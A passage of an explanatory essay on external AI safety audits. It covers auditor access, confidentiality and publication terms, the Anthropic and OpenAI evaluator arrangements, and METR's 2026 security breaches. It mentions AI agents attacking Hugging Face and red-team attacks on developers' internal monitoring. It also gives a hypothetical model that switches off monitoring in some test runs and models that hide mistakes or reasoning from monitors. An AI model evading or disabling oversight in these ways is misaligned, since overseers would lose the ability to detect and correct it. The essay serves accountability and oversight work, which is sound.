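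Wider access gives the auditor more to leak or misuse. Someone with a version of the model that has no safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access might let an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. Even the auditor's notes on how it got past the safety filters would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and say AL2 is "clearly within reach" with existing technical and legal protections. They base this on published research and practice in other industries, but nobody has yet measured how often AI auditors leak secrets. Wider access also takes up the developer's staff time for setting up accounts, answering questions and supervising the work.

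A developer can't always make up for withholding one kind of access by offering another. Extra documents do little for an auditor who has a week to read them and run all the tests. Complete documentation may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, if the auditor can't look inside the model. But a company that wants to keep its training methods secret could disclose less about them in exchange for letting the auditor test the model more deeply.

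### Showing evidence without handing it over

Developers can often let auditors examine something without giving them a copy. For a model, the usual method is an application programming interface (API), through which the auditor sends requests while the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can also provide some grey-box and white-box tools, so an auditor doesn't need a copy of a model's weights to study how it works.

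The auditor can review documents and logs on the developer's premises. Other industries use supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks for such visits. On-site work suits material that the auditor needs to understand but not keep, such as an unredacted safety case. However, the visit may be too short to review all the evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers at first had two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

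In longer projects, auditors usually work on the developer's computers. The developer can block downloads, limit each person to the files they need, and set accounts to expire when the work ends. It can also record which files the auditor opens. This record helps trace leaks, but it could also show the developer what the auditor is investigating. One solution is to let only security staff see the record, and only when they suspect a leak. Auditors who run their own tests on the developer's machines have a similar worry, because a developer that learns the test questions could train its next model on them.

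Auditors can check some claims using only totals. To find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, an auditor doesn't have to read anyone's conversations. The developer can run the auditor's question over the private data and return a count or percentage, leaving out any number small enough to identify a person. Anthropic piloted aggregate answers from private data in August 2026, using about 250,000 conversations. However, an auditor who sees only totals can't tell whether the system sorted the conversations correctly. The auditor could add invented conversations with known answers and check that the system counts them correctly, but it would still need to know how the company chose the real ones.

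A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The developer could put in its private data and the auditor its private test, and both would receive only the agreed result, which protects the auditor's questions as well as the developer's secrets. However, Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations. Enclaves are also poorly suited to open-ended investigations, where the auditor doesn't know in advance what to calculate.

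### What Anthropic gave METR

METR had seen a good deal of confidential material before its staff began working inside Anthropic under the new arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

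In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Reuters story on NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The comparison with those teams matters because an average employee may see very little of the safety evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

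Three kinds of material remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged material (mainly confidential communications with lawyers) and details of model architecture, which is how the parts of a model fit together. Excluding customer data is easy to defend, and aggregate answers could fill some of the gap. Legal privilege could become a bigger problem if a company investigates its worst incidents through its lawyers. Architecture is a trade secret, but it can affect safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that reads what the model writes. METR could look for signs of this in its tests, but it couldn't check the design directly.

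So far only METR has this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers, each with its own publication rights. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third also get employee-like access. SecureBio is now in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after the review.

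Even very good access may not settle a question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR describes as high-access, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI started from particular questions instead of a general level of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets a different scope for each assessor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

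The six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will have access to relevant code, datasets and training results, and will be able to query copies of models saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable, since the most damaging evidence about a model may also reveal how OpenAI trained it.

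METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. It will receive saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

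Transluce will spend six weeks on site from early December, checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can appeal a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

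Goodfire's interpretability work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. Mowshowitz thought the work looked a lot like contracting, and it is hard to see which public claim about safety it would confirm or refute.

### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the pilots fell well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

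The critics' main concern is contact with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help auditors find their blind spots.

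Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since fired him. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he contrasts real employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job" and calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". The published terms support his description, though as a dismissed employee he may have a grievance.

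OpenAI's pilots compare well with the access levels on technical depth. Apollo's four months are several times the 20 business days in the EU Code. Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models, which is close to white-box access. In January, Charnock and colleagues said no outside evaluator had tried that on a closed model. But the access levels were meant for testing what a model can do, so they are a poor measure of whether an auditor can find out what happened inside a company. For that, Slack messages and unplanned conversations may be more useful than the model's internal calculations. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks were a main part of the Anthropic pledge that Altman said OpenAI would match.

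OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved and seek formal statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

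OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard. But AEF-1 already called for giving evaluators enough technical access to assess whatever they are examining, and the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions for embedded evaluators in September. In October, METR had written that outside experimenters should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Anthropic had already given METR close to that level of access. The lack of a standard might explain why OpenAI started small, but Altman did not make his promise conditional on one.

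A better argument for OpenAI's caution is that Slack contains much that is unrelated to any audit, and METR now has a team inside OpenAI's main rival. But Anthropic accepted the same risk, and OpenAI could have given METR broader access with exclusions like Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. They haven't finalised the details. Transluce will also publish what access it requested during the first pilot, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

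## Writing the confidentiality and publication terms

Once the developer and the auditor have agreed on access, they have to write down what the auditor may do with what it learns. They need to read the confidentiality and publication clauses together, because a promise that the auditor may publish its findings is worth little if another clause treats those findings as the developer's confidential information.

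Contract terms are rarely public in this field, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The excerpts seem to come from at least two contracts, since the tester is a "Supplier" in one and a "Researcher" in another.

### What the auditor may do with the information

The definition of confidential information matters most, because nearly every other clause relies on it. OpenAI's Supplier contract treats as confidential any information about the company that the tester gets through the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that someone else was entitled to pass on. Protecting the company's information is normal, but this definition also covers an auditor's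 findings, because they are its work product. Since the terms are confidential too, the auditor needs permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report.

Another definition covers models that are not public on the date the tester wants to publish, including individual versions, their outputs, and anything the tester discovers by using them. Suppose a tester finds that an early version gives serious help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI fixes the problem before release. The early version never becomes public, so on a literal reading the finding stays confidential. The same would be true of findings about a model that the company only used internally. A narrower definition would list what needs protecting, such as model weights, training methods, customer data and unfixed vulnerabilities, and would explicitly exclude the auditor's conclusions.

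The clause on permitted use stops an auditor from selling what it learns or using it to help a rival. OpenAI's terms let the Supplier use confidential information only to do the work for OpenAI, although a separate clause allows non-commercial research that OpenAI approves. If an auditor invents a better test for deception while working at OpenAI, this limit, applied strictly, could stop it from using the test at another company. A more sensible clause would protect OpenAI's specific secrets and let the auditor keep its general methods.

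The agreement should also name the people or roles who may see the material, and say whether they include the auditor's managers, lawyers and subcontractors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to material that only a closed group inside METR may see. The team now working at Anthropic is closed off in this way, and according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch the team's mistakes, so the agreement should give access to at least one senior reviewer from outside the team. The agreement should also say which AI systems may process the material. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had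 AI agents do much of their analysis, and a developer could reasonably object to an auditor running its logs through a competitor's model.

OpenAI's published excerpts contain no clause on returning or deleting material, though the full contracts may. Returning material is simple when the auditor has worked on the developer's computers, but the auditor then has no evidence to cite if the developer later disputes the report. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the evidence for a fixed period and let the auditor consult it to defend or correct its findings. Deletion can also protect the auditor. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention" where needed, which means it does not store their requests and so keeps no copy of their private test questions.

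One of OpenAI's excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the company discloses the information. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets, but the excerpt does not specify who decides what counts as one. Many users may have moved to a newer model within two years, so it would be better to tie the end date to an event, such as the model's release or the repair of a vulnerability.

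### Comment, redaction and approval

Under a right to comment, the developer reads a draft and points out errors or secrets, and the auditor decides what to change. The developer can't formally hide anything this way, but its comments can still change how a report reads. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that OpenAI's feedback on their Hugging Face report led them to edit its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that a wish not to deter developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was blunter, and publishing the developer's comments with the report would help.

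A redaction right lets the developer remove defined kinds of detail from a report, which may leave a conclusion without the evidence for it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it took out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that none of this affected the conclusions. The loss could be greater in Apollo's pilot. UA.News reported that Apollo will publish its own conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that appears with them. If Apollo found that a model had tried to subvert its controls, readers might learn that but not how often it happened or how serious the attempts were. How much is lost depends on who decides whether a passage falls into a category and on how narrow the categories are, since one such as "commercially sensitive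 information" would cover almost anything embarrassing.

An approval right lets the developer hide the auditor's conclusion too, and if the terms are secret, the developer can also hide that it refused approval. It will seldom need to refuse outright, because an auditor that knows the developer can refuse has a reason to soften the wording before submitting the draft. If the contract sets no deadline, the developer can also delay its answer until the finding no longer matters.

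A clause that looks like a redaction right can be an approval right, depending on how the contract defines "confidential." The contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the developer's consent. That gives the developer only a redaction right if the definition is narrow, but lets it block publication entirely if the definition includes the auditor's own work product, as it does in OpenAI's 2025 terms. Those terms also require OpenAI's written approval before any publication. OpenAI says this is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a right to comment is enough to correct facts, and a redaction right is enough to protect secrets.

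### Disputes, retaliation and exceptions

Someone has to settle disagreements between the auditor and developer about redactions. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee, and redaction disputes could follow the same route. A board committee is a better judge than the manager whose product the report criticises, though it is still part of the company. An outside arbitrator who has signed the same confidentiality terms could read the disputed passage and rule within days. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, METR may instead say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the text. That puts some pressure on Anthropic, but readers cannot tell who is right without seeing the passage.

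Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract can rule out lawsuits over good-faith findings, and it can bar the developer from ending the work early or withholding fees because of an interim result. But it can't easily require the developer to invite the same auditor back.

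The agreement should also protect the developer's staff by saying what they may discuss with the auditor, and the company should promise not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid the auditor. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the firings were justified but expects them to have a chilling effect.

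Finally, the agreement needs exceptions for people who should hear about a problem even if the public cannot. In its letter, the forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with the company's board. A board can safely read the unredacted report, so redactions made for the public should not apply to its copy.

One of OpenAI's excerpts allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the tester must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Those conditions make sense when a court demands documents for a commercial lawsuit, but they don't help an auditor that wants to volunteer a warning to a regulator. Telling the company first could defeat the purpose of the warning. A stronger clause would name the agencies that the auditor may contact without asking the company. It should also say that nothing in the agreement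 restricts lawful whistleblowing by anyone on either side. The law may protect such reports anyway, but a worried employee may not know that.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations that followed, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about revealing trade secrets and about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the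 same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that seeking significant control did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, so the description may still fit some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

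OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This account is hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI had published eleven months earlier, unless it had since changed them. OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood also did not fit this account. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

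On 15 October Anthropic announced its three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the second and third don't, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge, NDTV reported. A day earlier, METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, had proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions. Reuters had published its story that week, so bad publicity may have helped bring about these terms, though the talks were already making progress.

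In its announcement, Anthropic also set four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models. One, as Infobae describes it, is freedom to publish without prior restrictions. By that standard, first-tier evaluators such as SecureBio are not yet independent enough.

Publication terms differ across OpenAI's November pilots. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI attests to it, meaning that OpenAI formally states that it is true. If an employee said that a safety test had been skipped and Apollo could find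 no record of this, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

Mowshowitz notes that Transluce will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction resembles the one on unreleased models in OpenAI's 2025 terms, and it could cover some of the company's riskiest systems. Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses.

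Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is reasonable. Different projects need different access, but there is less reason to give each auditor different publication rights. A common publication clause would also make it harder for a developer to play auditors off against each other.

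The table compares these terms with OpenAI's earlier ones and with the forum's letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October. The Anthropic column is based on accounts by Infobae, NDTV and Clubic, and the column on OpenAI's pilots is based mostly on the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | OpenAI's testing terms, 19 November 2025 | Evaluators' open letter, 18 September 2026 | Anthropic's tiers, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI's pilots, 16 November 2026 |
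|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Excerpts from signed contracts | Proposed minimum conditions | Company policy; only METR is in the top tier | Separate agreements with four assessors |
| **Who decides whether to publish** | OpenAI, in writing | The evaluator | Tier 1: Anthropic. Tiers 2 and 3: the evaluator | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
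| **What the developer can remove** | Confidential information, including the tester's work product | Only what is needed to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security or public safety | Tiers 2 and 3: information in narrow, predefined categories | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| **What the auditor can say about limits and redactions** | No provision in the excerpts | The nature of its access and the broader terms of the evaluation | Tiers 2 and 3: whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Apollo: how redactions and declined attestations affect its conclusions |
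| **Other protections** | Payment never depends on the result | Several evaluators with differing views; access like that of senior risk staff; direct contact with the board; no retaliation | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally | Transluce can appeal access decisions as far as a board committee |

The letter asks for more than either company has given, but it allows some limits on publication through a "time-limited redaction process". The time limit would stop a developer from reviewing a draft indefinitely, but it is less clear whether the redactions should ever expire.

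### How much control developers need

Protecting trade secrets is the developers' strongest reason to have some control over reports. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public, and a published secret can't be made secret again. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what someone needs to know to judge a model's risk. For instance, details of a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it has started hiding its mistakes. The developer has a legitimate reason to remove those details, but not to remove the conclusion that the model hides its mistakes.

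Control over reports also does little to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival, which is the leak companies seem to fear most, because an evaluator who planned to do this would have little reason to put the secrets in a public report. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Restricting access in this way, or limiting whom an evaluator may work for next, addresses the risk more directly than a right to approve reports could.

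Developers have good reason to worry about auditors' security. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Small nonprofits that hold the secrets of several AI companies are obvious targets, and a developer is entitled to insist on good security before it shares anything. But theft is a problem of storage and access, and the developer would face it even if the auditor published nothing. Publication creates a separate risk when a report describes an exploitable weakness. The developer can remove the technical details until it has fixed the weakness.

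Anthropic's argument about new auditors is the only one that supports an approval right. An inexperienced team might misread a test or fail to recognise a secret, and if Anthropic had only a right to comment, the team might ignore its comments. According to Clubic, new partners start with fewer publication rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary resources and skills. This is defensible as a probationary measure, but Anthropic decides when the probation ends. It has said only that it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review, by which time it will know whether it likes what SecureBio found. A fixed end date, or criteria applied by someone outside the company, would remove much of the suspicion that wider rights depend on favourable findings. In the meantime, an auditor on probation should be free to tell readers that Anthropic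 had to approve its report.

The auditors have the stronger argument about approval, but they have not shown that they could do without redaction, and they have largely stopped asking to. METR has accepted redactions from both companies, and developers would probably share much less if auditors could publish whatever they saw. The two sides still disagree about how broad the categories of redactable information should be, who applies them, and whether the auditor may tell readers what happened during redaction.

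### A weak and a strong publication clause

The two clauses below are the author's illustration and do not come from any real contract. The weak one reads:

> The Auditor will send the Company a draft of anything it wants to publish about the audit. The Auditor will publish only what the Company has approved in writing. All results of the audit are the Company's confidential information.

The strong one is longer because it has to say what the company may remove and what happens in a dispute:

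> The Auditor decides whether, when and in what words to publish its findings. It will send the Company a draft 20 business days before publishing. In that time the Company may comment, and may require the Auditor to remove specific text that would reveal model weights or architecture, training methods, personal or customer data, or a method of causing serious harm or defeating a safeguard. The Company may not require the Auditor to remove a conclusion, or to remove anything because it is unfavourable. The Auditor may say where it removed text, on what ground, and whether it agrees. An independent reviewer named in this agreement will settle any dispute within ten business days, and the Auditor may publish the undisputed text meanwhile. The Auditor may restore text removed to protect a safeguard once the Company has fixed the weakness, or after 90 days, unless the reviewer finds that publishing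 it would still be dangerous.

Suppose the auditor finds that an unreleased model switched off part of the company's monitoring in 9 of 300 test runs. Under the weak clause, the company could refuse publication, leave the email unanswered, or offer to approve a report saying that the audit had "identified opportunities to strengthen monitoring". The auditor could not tell anyone the result, and might need permission even to warn the board or a regulator, because the clause makes no exception for them.

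Under the strong clause, the auditor could publish the finding and the count of 9 successful runs in 300. The company could remove the steps that the model used to switch off the monitoring, and could publish its own reply if it thought the test was unrealistic. If the company argued that even the number of successful runs would help an attacker, the reviewer would decide. The company would be taking a real risk, because the auditor could publish a mistaken finding, but the company would first have 20 business days to show the auditor the mistake.

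## Handling information from several competing developers

An auditor may owe confidentiality to several competing developers at once. Between June and November 2026, METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, and the results of an attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR's list of updates. Each company has to trust that METR won't pass its secrets to the other, even by accident.

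### Why share an auditor with a rival

The main benefit of auditing several developers is being able to compare them. If a developer says its monitoring is thorough, an auditor who has worked only there has little basis for judging the claim. After seeing the monitoring at four companies, an auditor can tell whether one company's is unusually weak, and whether a problem is common in the industry or specific to one firm.

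Auditors also carry lessons from one developer to the next. METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March and, together with Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. People who have learned to fool one monitoring system will probably find the flaws in the next one faster, and they can use that skill without telling the second company anything about the first. But warning the second company about a specific flaw they found at the first would reveal the first company's secret.

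Developers can also test each other's models without an auditor. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some outside safeguards switched off, and published their results in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. No third party had to hold both companies' secrets, but each company was grading a competitor. The method also can't extend to unreleased models or incident logs unless rivals are willing to share them.

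An auditor that works for competing developers can leak their information in a careless conversation or have it stolen. Rivals can also infer confidential information from what the auditor says publicly or declines to say. And the auditor might favour one client, perhaps the one that gives it the most work.

Unequal access can distort a comparison between developers even if the auditor is impartial. An auditor who spends six months inside one company and two weeks inside another will usually find more problems at the first. The more open company then looks worse, which gives the other a reason to keep restricting access. A fair comparison needs roughly equal access, or at least a clear statement of how the access differed.

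### METR's confidentiality policy

In February 2026, METR described a confidentiality policy with six levels, which cover the models it tests, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know what a non-public model can do, who developed it, or when METR is testing it. More of METR's staff can see its own methods, tasks and infrastructure, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

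Slack channels and documents carry a prefix showing their confidentiality level, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. Nobody can share a document outside METR without marking it for sharing, and METR centrally manages Slack channel membership.

Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab". They use these names even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, because someone might overhear them or one of them might be wrong about what the other knows.

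METR also lets only the researchers on an evaluation send requests to the model and read its answers. They work in a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code, so colleagues can't learn about the model from the researchers' changes. These information barriers limit what an employee could steal or accidentally reveal.

New METR staff go through background and reference checks, then one-to-one training in which a trainer questions them as an outsider might. They need the practice because even an honest answer can reveal confidential information. For example, if staff say no whenever METR isn't testing a company's next model, and decline to comment whenever it is, then declining to comment reveals that METR is testing the model. METR's policy therefore lists confirming that it does *not* have access as an easy mistake to make, and gives staff standard replies to sensitive questions. Other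 risks it lists are meeting titles on screens outside conference rooms, poor soundproofing, and forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects where staff may have inside knowledge.

Under another rule, METR staff should not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks. Except in official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because a listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models would take the remark as information about those models. A drawback of the rule is that the people best placed to correct a false public belief about a company may have to stay quiet.

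METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. It has a Slack channel where staff can report possible lapses, and it praises people who handle secrets carefully. The published description includes no figures from the log, although those figures would be the best evidence of how well the rules work.

Separating audit teams by developer also makes comparison harder. If the people who know Anthropic's monitoring never talk to the people who know OpenAI's, METR has little advantage over two separate auditors. Someone has to see both audits, and a reasonable arrangement would be a group that reads every team's findings. Its members would not see the underlying training methods or architecture, and would take no part in embedded work. The group should be very small, because its members would become the most attractive targets for a thief or a recruiter.

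### The security incidents of March and May 2026

The policy mostly addresses careless talk and insiders. In its security update of 31 August, METR (2026) described two cases in which outsiders attacked.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server behind a Google login. An AI system had written much of the app, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential it used to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

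METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because its own evaluations use enormous numbers of requests and routinely produce strange errors. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill and had no spending limit. But the separation inside METR meant that the researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models, and the stolen key worked only on public models.

METR's safeguards worked less well in May. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, phished staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public viewer for test transcripts, where a bug allowed access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only data from public models, but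 somebody had mistakenly added some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any private data.

An information barrier depends on people putting information on the correct side of it. METR's barrier around sensitive data didn't protect outputs that were already in the wrong database. METR had taken the faulty system offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

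METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, hired a head of security, and added alerts for unusual use of keys. It deserves credit for publishing the details, which few organisations would volunteer, though it first showed the post to several AI companies and made minor changes to the wording. Before the incidents, METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security standard under which an outside accountant examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time. A developer would learn more from a Type II report, which covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

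### Cool-off periods, observers and bans on parallel work

Evaluators remember confidential information however securely it is stored. In the October talks that Reuters reported, the parties discussed observers and a ban on parallel work as ways to stop leaks to rivals. The protocols that OpenAI announced in November also include cool-off periods.

A ban on auditing competing developers at the same time is easy to check, but by itself it does little to stop evaluators from carrying what they remember from one developer to the next. An evaluator could finish at OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, knowing just as much as if the two jobs had overlapped. A cooling-off period between jobs addresses this, but it also keeps the evaluator away from other audits for longer.

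A waiting period could be hard to staff, because the field is small: CNBC describes it as a handful of small groups. Apollo Research is putting six people into OpenAI for four months. If each of them then had to wait six months before embedding anywhere else, they could do embedded work for only four months in every ten, and keeping six people in place all year would take a pool of 15. With a twelve-month wait, it would take 24. They could do other work while waiting, such as testing public models, but embedded auditing would still need more than twice as many people.

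Demand for evaluators is also likely to grow. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations, covering different risks, and to let them report where their conclusions differ. If five developers each took three organisations, there would be 15 places to fill. If only three organisations were available, each would have to work at all five companies.

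Strict exclusivity could also make auditors less independent. An auditor who is allowed to work with only one developer will find it harder to stop working with that developer. After a year or two of seeing only one company's systems, the auditor may start to think that company's practices are normal.

It makes more sense to restrict individual auditors from working with competing developers than to restrict whole organisations. METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, bar people from switching teams for a while, and still learn from both companies. How long someone has to wait should depend on what they saw. A release date stops being sensitive once the model is out, while a new training method might stay sensitive for a year or more. Someone who saw only a model's answers may not need to wait at all.

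Observers are the least attractive of these measures. A developer's employee sitting beside the evaluators can stop them from copying a document but not from remembering it, and learns exactly what they are investigating. Observers would do the most harm in interviews. CNBC reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up and deal with third parties. OpenAI disputed his account, but an observer would still be unlikely to encourage a nervous employee to talk. Supervision seems reasonable for reading a few highly sensitive documents, where the developer could also provide the room and the computer.

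Developers can also control which people an auditor sends. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must approve the embedded staff, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, and supplies the devices they use on site. Screening is sensible when people have recently worked with a rival, but a developer could use the same power to keep out an evaluator who was tough on it last time. Developers would be less likely to do this if they had to give a written reason for each rejection and the auditor could publish that reason in general terms.

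These restrictions don't help if a rival buys the auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI would have owned a company that Anthropic had invested in, along with any confidential information Goodfire held about its other clients. A contract should require the auditor to tell its clients before any such sale and to return or delete their material before the new owner takes control.

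### The Frontier Risk Report

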